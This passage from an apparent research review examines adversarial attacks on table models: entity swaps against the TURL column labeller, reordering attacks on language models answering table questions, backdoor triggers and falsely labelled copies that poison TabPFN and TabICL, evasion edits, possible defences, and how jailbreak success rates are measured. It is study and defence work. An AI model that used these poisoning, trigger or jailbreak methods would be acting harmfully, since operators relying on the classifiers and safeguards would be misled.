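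The importance scores contributed little to the attack. Choosing entries by score lowered F1 by only about 3 points more than choosing them at random, whether the attacker swapped 20% or 80% of the column. When the attacker swaps every entry, the order makes no difference, so the attacker could have produced the 70% drop without the scores.

### The stated goal and the reported score

In the worked example, the column lost the label "athlete" but kept "person", so its recall fell from 100% to 50% and its F1 to 67%. By the formal definition this attack failed, because "person" appears in both sets of labels. F1 can therefore fall a long way across a dataset even when few attacks succeed by that definition. An attack that removes all of a column's labels does succeed, even though TURL assigned no false labels.

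Koleva and colleagues don't report how many columns ended up with no label in common with the original. Readers can't work this out from F1, because it pools the labels of all columns, including those that TURL labelled wrongly before the attack. The 70% drop in F1 is therefore not an attack success rate and shouldn't be compared with the success rates of attacks like advICL.

Some of the lost recall may not reflect labelling errors. Deng and colleagues gave each column the Freebase types that all its entities share. If every athlete in a column is also an author, the column is labelled "author" as well as "athlete". The replacements must be athletes but need not be authors, and if they are not, "author" is no longer correct. A labeller that correctly dropped it would still lose recall against the old labels. Requiring replacements to share the column's most specific type prevents this only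 where the other types contain that type, as "person" contains "athlete". The paper does not report how often other combinations occur.

### Replacing the headers

Koleva and colleagues also attacked a version of TURL that reads a table's headers and caption but not its entries. They replaced headers with words that an embedding model placed near them, so "Player" might become "Competitor".

| Headers replaced | F1 | Precision | Recall |
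|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.24 | 89.91 | 90.58 |
| 20% | 78.4 | 81.1 | 76.0 |
| 40% | 77.1 | 80.7 | 73.8 |
| 60% | 75.2 | 79.1 | 72.2 |
| 80% | 65.1 | 71.4 | 60.4 |
| All | 51.2 | 60.4 | 44.4 |

Replacing all the headers lowered F1 by 43%. Here the model did give more wrong labels, up from 10 to 29 for every 100 correct ones by the same calculation as before.

Replacing the first 20% of headers lowered the score by 12 points, but going from 20% to 60% lowered it by only three more. Rounding could explain this. The median test table has three columns of linked entities, and if the attack always replaced at least one header but otherwise rounded down, it would replace one header in such a table at 20%, 40% and 60%.

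The replacements didn't have to meet any equivalent of the same-type condition, and words with similar representations aren't always synonyms. If "Director" became "Manager" in a table of films, a human reader might also label the column differently, so part of the drop may be reasonable.

Many recent labellers would be immune to this attack because they are never given headers. *Interpretable Column Annotation with LLM-Symbolized Decision Process Materialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind advICL) assumes that headers are unavailable. *LakeHopper* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) withholds them because they are often missing, uninformative or inconsistent.

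The complete version of TURL uses both entries and headers, along with a learned representation for each entity that appeared often enough in its training data. It scored 94.75 on the same test, and Koleva and colleagues didn't attack it. It might keep a label when an attacker changes only the entries or only the headers. But an entity that wasn't in the training data has no learned representation, so swapping in such entities could also remove information that the names-only version never used.

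### Entities in both training and test tables

A problem with the test data prompted the study. Deng and colleagues put no table in both the training and test sets, but they didn't separate the entities, so a footballer in a training table could reappear in a test table with the same label. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) describes the same risk in other language datasets, where researchers shuffle the examples and split them at random.

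Koleva and colleagues counted the overlap for the five largest types in WikiTables, the collection that TURL's test draws on. The last column below shows how many entities are left for the filtered pool.

| Type | Entities | Also in training tables | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 47,852 | 61.0% | 18,637 |
| Location | 34,073 | 62.6% | 12,746 |
| Professional athlete | 17,588 | 62.2% | 6,640 |
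| Organization | 9,904 | 71.9% | 2,782 |
| Sports team | 8,207 | 80.9% | 1,567 |

For another 15 types, every entity appeared in both sets, so the filtered pool has no replacements for them. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handled columns of those types. Koleva and colleagues also report leakage in VizNet, a second standard collection, but give no figures.

This overlap makes high scores weaker evidence of a model's ability to label new columns. A model trained on a column of athletes that includes Messi can use his name to label another column he appears in, but may still fail on a column of athletes who weren't in its training data.

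However, shared entities aren't always a flaw in a test, because real tables repeat entities too. There are only about 200 countries, so the same ones keep appearing, and famous athletes also recur. The original test is probably a fair guide for somebody who wants to label more Wikipedia tables, but it probably greatly overstates how accurately the labeller would handle a company's columns of its own customers and products.

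### A fragile model or an unfamiliar column?

The results could mean either that TURL is fragile, because it fails after a change that doesn't affect the correct label, or that the attack removes the names TURL had memorised and so measures how well it generalises to new ones.

The most dramatic figure fits the second reading better. When the attacker swaps every entry, the column keeps only its original length and its position beside the others. The result is a new column of athletes, which somebody could upload without meaning to mislead anyone.

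Table models have lost similar amounts of accuracy with no attacker involved. *ArcheType* (Feuer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested Doduo, a model trained on the VizNet collection, on a different collection, SOTAB, using the same types where possible. Its score fell from 84.8% to 23.8%. The paper explains that a model that has learned "location" from Broadway and SoHo in New York may not recognise Corcovado and Lapa in Rio de Janeiro. Sun and colleagues cite a similar drop, from 90% to 35%, for a model called Sato. New collections also differ in format and in how they define their types, so unfamiliar names can't fully explain these drops.

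In Koleva and colleagues' experiments, dissimilar replacements lowered F1 more than random ones did, even in the filtered pool, where every entity was new to TURL. If only novelty mattered, both kinds should have lowered F1 equally, so the extra drop must have had another cause. It could be a real weakness in the model, or just the odd and mistyped entities that a search for dissimilar ones tends to turn up.

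Deng and colleagues had also tried the names-only version of TURL on two other collections without retraining it. It labelled 88.8% of 107 columns correctly in one and 74.5% of 416 in the other. These tests were easier because they covered only 24 types and required just one label per column, and some of the entities had presumably appeared in training. Even so, the results suggest that an F1 of 26.5 understates how well TURL labels the columns of an ordinary new table.

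Both readings also leave out how little a name reveals. Most people can tell that an unfamiliar name belongs to a person, but not that the person is an athlete. The names-only TURL had the same difficulty before any attack, with an F1 of 98.44 for "person", 87.11 for "professional athlete" and 58.86 for "actor". Labelling narrow types requires knowledge of individual entities, which no general rule about names can replace. Some of what looks like memorisation is therefore knowledge the task requires, and TURL fails on obscure athletes partly because it lacks that knowledge.

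Researchers could test whether unfamiliar names explain the attack's effect by removing from the training columns every entity that occurs in the test set, retraining TURL and scoring it on the untouched test columns. If F1 fell to near 27, unfamiliar names would be enough to explain the effect. If it stayed near 80, most of the damage would come from how the attack selects its replacements. Researchers could also swap in dissimilar athletes that TURL had seen in training. If TURL still dropped the label, it would be fragile even on familiar names.

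On the present evidence, the attack looks mainly like a harsh test of generalisation, with some extra damage from the choice of unusual entities.

### Is this a black-box attack on a large language model?

Koleva and colleagues call their attack black-box because it uses only the classifier's prediction scores. The ranking step requires score access, so it couldn't run against a service that returned only labels. The attacker must also be able to send the marker for a hidden entry, though a blank cell might work instead.

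To choose replacements, an attacker needs a stock of entities sorted by type and, for the filtered pool, a record of which ones appeared in the target's training data. Outsiders rarely have such a record. Koleva and colleagues describe the embedding model they used for headers as "independent", which may imply that the one for entries came from TURL itself. If it did, the main attack used the target model's internals and wasn't strictly black-box.

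Since ranking the entries adds only about 3 points, an attacker could pick entries at random and find dissimilar replacements with a public embedding model, without ever calling the target. Hiding a column labeller's scores would therefore give it very little protection.

The term "large language model" fits TURL less well, although Shayegani and colleagues present the entity swap as a weakness of large language models that classify tables. TURL doesn't write text or follow instructions. It has four layers and started from TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Its published dimensions imply roughly 14 million weights, not counting its learned entity representations. LLaMA-7B, one of the small models in the advICL experiments, is about 500 times that size.

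A large language model also labels columns by a different procedure. In the system that Feuer and colleagues built, a program samples some entries from the column and puts them in a prompt with the instructions. The model writes an answer, and if that isn't one of the permitted types, the program assigns it to one that is. This would change the attack in several ways:

- A swapped entry has no effect unless the program happens to sample it.
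- The program always ends up with a label, so a successful attack would produce a wrong label instead of a missing one.
- The model has read about many athletes who never appeared in TURL's training tables, so replacing one well-known name with another should do less harm.

### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the entity swap on another table model or a current large language model. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) tests how stable large language models are at column labelling, but it varies the wording of the instructions and leaves the entries unchanged. The closest experiment on large language models is in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024), which tests how models answer questions about tables. It replaces the answer in a table with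 a false one of the same data type to check whether the model reads the table or relies on what it memorized from Wikipedia.

Anyone who repeats the swap on a prompted model will need an easier set of labels. *TableLlama* (2023) reports results on TURL's column data, with headers and captions included and no attack. GPT-4 had an F1 of 31.75 on a sample of 500 columns, and GPT-3.5 had 30.88. Both are barely above TURL's 26.5 with every entry swapped, so an attack would have had few correct labels to change. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the task scored 94.39, about the same as TURL without swaps.

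GPT-4 could surely identify the athletes, but it had to choose from hundreds of Freebase types, some with very long technical names, and the list was probably harder for it to handle than the columns. Both GPT models are now three years old, but the problem remains. Sun and colleagues found that prompted language models gave labels outside the permitted set for 2.7% to 47.6% of columns.

Other table models might resist the swap better if they make more use of the neighbouring columns. *Annotating Columns with Pre-trained Language Models* (Suhara, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Doduo, which reads the whole table at once. On the WikiTables data, it had an F1 of 91.37, compared with 82.45 for a version that saw only the target column. An entity swap leaves the other columns unchanged, so a column of sports beside the altered names could still suggest "athlete". However, the swap still misled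 TURL, which also lets each entry draw on the rest of its row.

Broader knowledge may help too. *TabEmb* (2026) describes a labeller that uses a large language model's representations of the columns. It beat Doduo by a wider margin on rare types than on common ones, which the paper attributes to the language model's richer world knowledge. If TURL fails mainly because it lacks knowledge, such a labeller's performance should drop less when the names change.

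*Retrieve-and-Verify* (2025) still includes the WikiTables data, with its leakage, among its benchmarks. *ZTab* (2026) offers a way around the problem by learning from a list of types and from table headers, without any real column entries. This training can't teach it the entities in the test, although any pretrained model inside it may have been trained on text that mentions them.

Newer models trained on huge collections of tables can have a worse form of leakage. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) searched the training data of one such family for a dataset on women's employment and found all 753 test rows there, with their answers. A large language model was probably trained on most of Wikipedia, so no split of the Wikipedia tables would give it unfamiliar entities. Researchers would have to use private tables, or entities that became known only after the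 model's training ended.

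## Which weaknesses do newer models show when they read tables?

An entity swap changes the names in a column. Dong, Chen and colleagues found in *The Power of Order* (2026) that an attacker can also mislead a language model by rearranging a table's rows and columns, without changing any cell. Other recent models learn a task from labelled rows as they make a prediction, and a few false rows can change their answers.

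### Why order shouldn't matter

Each row of a table usually describes one thing and each column one property. Moving Serena Williams's row below Usain Bolt's doesn't change either athlete's year of birth, so the answer to "Who was born first?" should stay the same. The exceptions are questions about the layout itself, such as what the last row contains. Dong and colleagues removed these questions, which made up at most 3% of any dataset they used.

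A language model reads the table as a single stretch of text, which a program writes out row by row:

> Name | Sport | Born
> Serena Williams | tennis | 1981
> Usain Bolt | athletics | 1986

Here "1981" comes just before "Usain Bolt", though he wasn't born that year. If the "Born" column moves to the front, "1981" comes just before "Serena Williams" instead. A model that relies partly on which words are close together may treat the two versions differently.

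Dong and colleagues measured attention inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered a question about which sports competition had the largest average attendance. After a harmful rearrangement of the table, the model's attention to the correct competition fell to about a fifth of its former level, while attention across the boundaries between rows rose by half. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that the model was relying on entries that just happened to be next to each other.

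### Finding a harmful order

A table with ten rows of data and five columns has about 435 million possible orders, too many to try. The main attack, called ATP, gets around this by allowing blurred orders during the search. It represents the order of the rows as a grid of weights, $D_r$, in which a row might be 90% in first place and 10% in second. A second grid, $D_c$, does the same for the columns. Small changes to the weights have small effects on the model, so the attacker can follow the gradient towards

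$$\max_{D_r,\,D_c}\; -\log P(A \mid D_r T D_c,\ Q)\;-\;\lambda\,[H(D_r)+H(D_c)]$$

Here $T$ is the table, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer. The first term grows as the correct answer becomes less likely. $H$ measures how blurred the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for blurring. After 20 steps, the attacker rounds the weights to the nearest real order, keeping the header row on top. This takes about ten seconds per question on one graphics processor.

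ATP needs the model's weights, so it isn't a black-box attack. Dong and colleagues compared it with random shuffles and an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful row and column orders, combines them and swaps some of their rows or columns. The search takes 30 calls per question. An attacker with text-only access could run it if they had the correct answer and a judge to score the replies.

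### What reordering did to the answers

The scores below are for WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. Gemini 2.5 compared each reply with the correct answer and scored it from 0 to 1. These scores agreed well with people's ratings of 500 replies.

| Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Evolutionary search | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
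| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | |

TableLLM lost almost a third of its score after one random shuffle, even though it was trained specifically to answer questions about tables.

The single shuffle is the most convincing result, because nobody picked the order for its effect. The next two columns report only the worst of many replies, so, as in the CatAttack tests, chance errors would lower the score even if order made no difference. Asking about the unaltered table 20 times would show how much of the drop comes from this selection, but the paper doesn't report this test.

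Rearranging columns lowered scores more than rearranging rows. Reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's score on WTQ to 0.91, while reversing the columns lowered it to 0.82. Moving a column changes the order of the text within every row, which moving a row does not do.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. One random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.96 to 0.68 on TATQA, a set of questions about financial reports, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 on FeTaQA, which requires answers in full sentences. Most FeTaQA questions require the model to look something up, while 43% of TATQA questions are numerical, so shuffling may do more harm when a model has to combine several cells.

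GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are both several generations old, and the paper has no results for newer commercial models. Its introduction says that harmful orderings transfer between model families, but the paper reports no test of this and leaves the use of a substitute model to future work.

### Models that learn from labelled rows

Companies also use tables to make predictions, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a network connection is part of an attack. The usual tools, such as XGBoost and random forests, combine many decision trees and must learn each task from a table of past cases. Developers train a tabular foundation model in advance, mostly on artificial tables, so it can handle a new task without further training. It uses in-context learning, taking labelled past cases as demonstrations in the same input as the new row.

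Unlike language models, these models usually work with numbers and categories, and they return a probability for each label instead of text. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, describes a model for tables with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer version, released in September 2026. TabICL is another model of this kind.

TabICL and TabPFN both turn each row into a list of numbers, then use the labelled rows to update the numbers for the new row. TabICL passes the result to a small neural network that picks the label. Recent versions of TabPFN take a weighted vote among the labelled rows, giving most weight to those that seem most relevant to the new one.

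### Ten poisoned rows among 2,000

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on detecting network attacks. They used two public datasets. CIC-IDS2017 covers ordinary network traffic, and N-BaIoT covers household devices that malware has taken over. In each trial, the model read 2,000 labelled connections, half benign and half malicious, and classified 1,000 others. The researchers repeated every test five times.

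They first removed duplicate rows, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any column that could separate the two classes almost perfectly by itself. The task was still easy, since both models classified more than 99% of connections correctly before any attack.

The strongest attack was a backdoor. The attacker takes a few labelled rows, sets certain columns to an extreme value (the trigger), and labels the rows "benign". The model should then also classify malicious connections with that value as benign.

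The researchers had rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger set the chosen columns to 10. If connections last 20 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, for example, the trigger corresponds to a connection of 70 seconds. A value this far from the average is rare or impossible in many columns, so the trigger is easy for a model to detect and would also be easy for a defender to detect.

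Nassiri and colleagues compared this with two attacks that don't change the measurements. In one, the attacker relabels malicious rows as benign. In the other, the attacker only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model reads, picking those most similar to rows of the opposite class. Each cell below gives the CIC-IDS2017 figure first.

| Attack | Result measured | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
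|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in 10 of 2,000 rows | Triggered malicious rows called benign | 95.9% / 100% | 99.7% / 99.7% |
| 20% of malicious labels flipped | Accuracy on ordinary rows | 98.9% / 99.6% | 88.2% / 86.9% |
| 20% of rows chosen from near the other class | Accuracy on ordinary rows | 99.6% / 99.9% | 99.7% / 99.9% |

Both models classified every malicious connection carrying the trigger in CIC-IDS2017 as benign when the trigger was in 40 or more rows. They still classified at least 99.8% of ordinary connections correctly when it was in 400 rows, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would not notice the attack. Changing which columns carried the trigger made little difference.

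Flipped labels did much less harm than the trigger. With 10% of labels flipped, both models stayed above 99% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. At 20%, TabICL's losses varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of about seven points. The two attacks have different goals, however, since the trigger gave the attacker control over chosen connections, while the scattered label flips slightly lowered overall accuracy.

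Choosing only genuine rows caused no systematic harm, even on the tenth of test connections closest to the opposite class. But rows near the boundary between classes can be informative as well as confusing, so selecting them may have been a poor method. In the SkillPoison experiments, attackers limited to correct records did serious damage by choosing ones that all supported the same faulty rule. Nassiri and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the one selection method they tried.

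### What the XGBoost comparison shows

XGBoost never classified a triggered malicious connection as benign. But it was trained only on clean data, so this result doesn't show that it resists poisoning, only that the trigger alone doesn't make it misclassify malicious traffic as benign. A more useful check would be how often TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classify triggered malicious connections as benign when none of the labelled rows contains the trigger, but the paper doesn't report that figure.

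*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) makes the fairer comparison by training conventional models on the same poisoned rows. To cause a wrong prediction for one target row, the attacker replaces a labelled row with an exact copy of the target row that carries the wrong label. The attacker must be able to edit the table and must know the target row's values, but doesn't need to query the model. Someone who records loan outcomes and is also applying for a loan might meet both requirements.

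The tests covered 30 datasets with two possible labels and up to 2,400 labelled rows. The figures are the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong.

| Model | One false copy |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 53% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% |
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| CatBoost, another method based on decision trees | 52% |
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 1.8% |

Three falsely labeled copies of a row changed 94% of TabICLv2's predictions and 97% of TabPFN-3.5's. Copies with the correct label changed almost none, so the false label caused the errors. Predictions for other rows hardly changed. One falsely labeled copy changed anywhere from almost none to all of the predictions, depending on the dataset.

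This is far more efficient than flipping labels at random, because the false copy matches the row the attacker cares about. In TabPFN-3.5, it also changes how much the honest rows count. For the predictions that one copy changed, the average weights in the vote were:

| Labelled rows | Before the attack | With one false copy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rows with the correct label | 89% | 23% |
| Honest rows with the wrong label | 11% | 45% |
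| The false copy | | 31% |

The false copy won the vote only because the model also gave four times as much weight to genuine rows that happened to have the same label.

Alparslan argues that the models' inference is sound but the evidence is false. An exact match with a known outcome is normally the best evidence, and adding copies with the correct label fixed about four-fifths of the previously wrong predictions. Logistic regression resisted the attack because a single row barely affects it, but it was also the least accurate model without an attack. On this view, the weakness comes from learning well from individual cases, and tabular foundation models share it with conventional ones. With a foundation model, however, a false row can affect the very next prediction, and the attacker can then delete it.

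*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's design also affects how vulnerable it is. Replacing each value with its rank in the column, or flipping the labels of the most central rows, hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than it hurt an ordinary neural network retrained on the same altered rows. Ranking the values did not affect a third foundation model, Mitra, because it already does a similar conversion. Four other ways of corrupting the labelled rows hurt the ordinary network at least as much.

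### Changing the row itself

An attacker who can't change the labelled rows can alter the row that the model has to classify, which is called evasion. Nassiri and colleagues trained a substitute model on the target's probabilities and used the substitute's gradients to find harmful changes, so the attack needs access only to the target's probabilities. They limited the change in each column to a set maximum, from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations.

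They also added random noise within the same limits, which shows how much of an attack's success comes from choosing the direction of the changes. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's success rate was up to 38 percentage points higher than that of noise against TabPFN-2.5, and up to 38.5 points higher against XGBoost. For TabICL, the gap was 35 points at the smallest limit but under one point at the largest. On N-BaIoT, the largest gaps were between 51 and 54 points for all three models. Evasion thus works about as well on conventional models as on those that learn in context.

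The attack could change every column independently, however, so some of the altered rows may describe traffic that no computer could send.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks in which the attacker has full access to the model and the altered examples must obey the same rules as real data. On LCLD, a set of loan applications, TabPFNv2 correctly classified 59.7% of the targeted class before the attack and 9.0% after it. XGBoost fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. A network called STG fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so not every model is this vulnerable.

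In some cases, attackers could build their changes on another model instead of needing full access to the target. Changes built on VIME, a different kind of network, lowered TabPFNv2's score on LCLD to 9.9%, nearly as low as the direct attack did. On a dataset of web addresses, the same method lowered TabPFNv2's score only from 97% to 90%.

### What makes a table edit plausible

With images, researchers usually limit an attack by the total size of the change, since people don't notice small changes to pixels. This works badly for tables. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one cell, but a bank might then be right to refuse the loan. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), describes three kinds of rule that make an edit feasible:

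| Rule | Example | Studies that enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Some columns can't change | An applicant can't alter a date of birth | 33 |
| Values need the right type and range | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Columns must agree with each other | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt | 28 |

Only 13 studies enforced all three. Links between columns are the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to find and write down every rule. The original CIC-IDS2017 table, for instance, has columns for both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and the variance must be the square of the standard deviation. An attack that changes them independently creates an impossible row. Programs that generate artificial rows often break such rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of generated rows did.

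A feasible edit can still look suspicious, as when an income is within the permitted range but seems too large for the applicant's job. Only 11 of the 53 studies considered whether an edit would look realistic to an expert, and six considered whether it left the correct label unchanged. Some researchers reject these requirements, arguing that if a fraudster gets a loan by making changes that are possible in practice, the bank loses money whether or not the changes were subtle. Feasibility alone is a reasonable standard for measuring financial harm, but not for testing whether the model made an error.

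By these rules, reordering is unusually hard to detect, since every cell keeps its original value. Exact copies also pass checks on types, ranges and links, because all their values come from a real row and only the label is false. The extreme trigger is the easiest to reject. Nassiri and colleagues also tried weaker triggers, which added 0.25 to 8 standard deviations, but they don't report how well these worked.

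Text cells pose a separate risk for agents built on language models, which may take a sentence in a cell for an instruction.

### Shuffling and averaging

Shuffling a table once before the model reads it is a poor defence. It stops the attacker from choosing the order, but it also replaces orders that the model handles well. On WTQ, one shuffle would raise GPT-4o's score against the evolutionary search from 0.63 to about 0.78, but lower its score on untouched tables from 0.95 to the same level.

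Asking the question with several shuffles and taking the most common answer should work better. If every shuffle had an independent 78% chance of producing the right answer, a majority of five would be right about 93% of the time. But if the model always failed on the same 22% of questions, voting wouldn't help. Dong and colleagues suggest this kind of random reordering as a defence but don't test it, and their average scores don't show which case is closer to the truth.

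Sorting every table into one fixed order would need only one call to the model, but the model might handle that order poorly. For questions that involve calculation, the model could instead write a short program to run on the table. A program that adds up a column gives the same total in any row order, though the model could still misread the table when writing the program.

Averaging over several versions of a table does little to protect against false labels. By default, TabPFN and TabICL each combine eight versions, with the columns in a different order in each. Alparslan's attack succeeded against both models with this setting, and every version contained the false copy.

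### Checking values and sources

Checking value ranges would stop the crudest triggers, and checking links between columns would stop many careless evasion attacks. Neither would stop an attacker who knows the rules and follows them. One defence in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues makes the rules harder to guess by adding extra columns that a program calculates from the existing ones. Genuine rows always satisfy this calculation, but an attacker who doesn't know it will probably produce rows that don't.

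Alparslan proposes defending against exact copies by comparing each new row with the labelled ones before every prediction. In the experiments, this check flagged every poisoned row and 2% of ordinary rows. An attacker could probably avoid it by changing a value slightly, but the study didn't test whether such near-copies still mislead the models.

Provenance checks work for table rows as they do for text demonstrations, no matter how close a copy the false row is. The operator can restrict who may add or change labelled rows and record which rows the model read for each prediction. This record matters most when the model reads directly from a table that staff update all day, because the attacker may have deleted the false row by the time anyone looks. If the operator fixes the set of labelled rows in advance, the attacker has to insert the false row before then.

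### Training on altered tables

A developer can also train a model on altered tables with the correct answers. Dong and colleagues propose this for harmful orders, again without testing it. Djilani and colleagues tested two versions against evasion. One adjusted the foundation model's weights. The other left the weights unchanged and replaced labelled rows in the model's input with altered versions that kept their correct labels.

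The table shows how much of the targeted class TabPFNv2 still classified correctly under attack. WIDS is a set of hospital records.

| Dataset | No defence | Adjusted weights | Altered labelled rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| URL, web addresses | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| WIDS, hospital patients | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |

Altering the labelled rows worked much better, and accuracy without an attack changed by about a point or less. TabICL improved by similar or larger amounts. The test attack could make larger changes than those in the altered rows, so the rows didn't simply contain the same edits as the attack.

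Even with the defence, TabPFNv2 misclassified more than half of the attacked loan applications. TabTransformer, a conventional network trained on altered examples in the usual way, classified 69.9% of the attacked loan applications correctly, but only 52.9% of the attacked web addresses.

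## How far can the success rates and the four families be compared?

Each of the four families has its headline figures, but they count different things:

| Attack | Headline figure | What it counts | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| advICL (in-context) | 97.7% | Correct answers that became wrong, with a new search for each question | Scores, from a hundred calls or more per question |
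| DeepInception (induced) | 42% on GPT-4 | A judge's average harmfulness score, on which a complete refusal seems to count as 20% | Text only, from one call or a few |
| CatAttack (LLM-assisted) | 3 times the errors | Problems the model got wrong with any of three added sentences, relative to its normal error rate | Text only, after a search on a cheaper model |
| Entity swap (tabular) | 70% | The relative fall in F1 when the attacker replaces every entry | Scores, from about one call per entry |

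Nobody can convert one of these figures into another. Even two jailbreaks tested on the same model are often no easier to compare.

### One try or many

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attacks using success rates that were measured differently. They give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% on the old drug were alive after three. No doctor would conclude from these figures that the new drug was better. The term "attack success rate" makes these differences easy to miss because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. For jailbreaks it usually means the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered, however many tries that took.

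A study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The new attack collected 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and a scoring model chose the most promising one. GCG got only one reply per request. A request that works 1% of the time would work at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

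Far fewer tries can make a large difference. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

That figure holds only if every request has the same 10% chance. When 10% is an average over many requests, the rate for ten tries depends on how the successes are spread:

| Chance of success on one try | Average over one try | Average over ten tries |
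|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 65% |
| 20% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it moved others from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough over 49 tries.

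They then tested sending the plain request 50 times. On Llama 2 7B, this got answers to 83% of 160 requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, by Chu and colleagues (not the group behind BAM-ICL), had reported success rates on this model of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others, with about 50 tries each. The plain request had been given only one try, and succeeded 31% of the time. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over the plain request could have come from the extra tries.

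Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful either, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers such harmless requests isn't failing, and their inclusion may be one reason plain requests did so well.

The number of tries a success rate should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who wants information can ask 50 times and keep the best answer. A loan applicant who alters an application may get only one try, and won't know whether the change worked until the bank replies.

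### Requests the model would have answered anyway

The formula for labellers counts only answers that were right before the attack. Jailbreak studies often count every harmful reply, including replies to requests that the model would have answered without an attack. Hong and colleagues separated the two for 16 attacks on models with no added defence:

| Share of harmful requests | Six models behind APIs | Five smaller open models |
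|---|---|---|
| Answered when asked plainly | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Answered plainly but not under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Answered only under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Answered under attack, in total | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups of models. The open models look much easier to attack in the total because they answered more of the requests before any attack. One of them, Ministral-8B, answered 55% of the plain requests but on average 25% of the attacked ones, partly because it couldn't decode some of the disguises.

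### Judges that disagree

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the rate it reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

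| System | Real successes recognised | Failures counted as successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. A researcher who knew the error rates could correct for them. For system A, the corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. Few studies measure these error rates separately for each model, though there is evidence that they vary. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

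Xu, Hu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels. The best judge, a group of models that assess a reply from several angles, gave a success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. LlamaGuard, which was 47 times faster, was off by 8.33 points, and a single model asked for a yes or no was off by 11.66. These gaps can understate the errors, because false alarms and missed successes cancel out. For example, system A's judge is off by only 4 points but gets one verdict in five wrong.

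Hong and colleagues found the largest disagreement when they had the same saved replies judged in three ways. The replies came from the experiment in which four assistant models took turns helping to attack Qwen3-8B. The HarmBench judge requires a description of the forbidden behaviour, so they gave it the original request in one test and the full text of the attack in another. In the third, a different judge received only the reply.

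| Assistant | HarmBench judge, original request | HarmBench judge, attack text | Judge that saw only the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 18% | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 94% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 93% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 83% | 27% |

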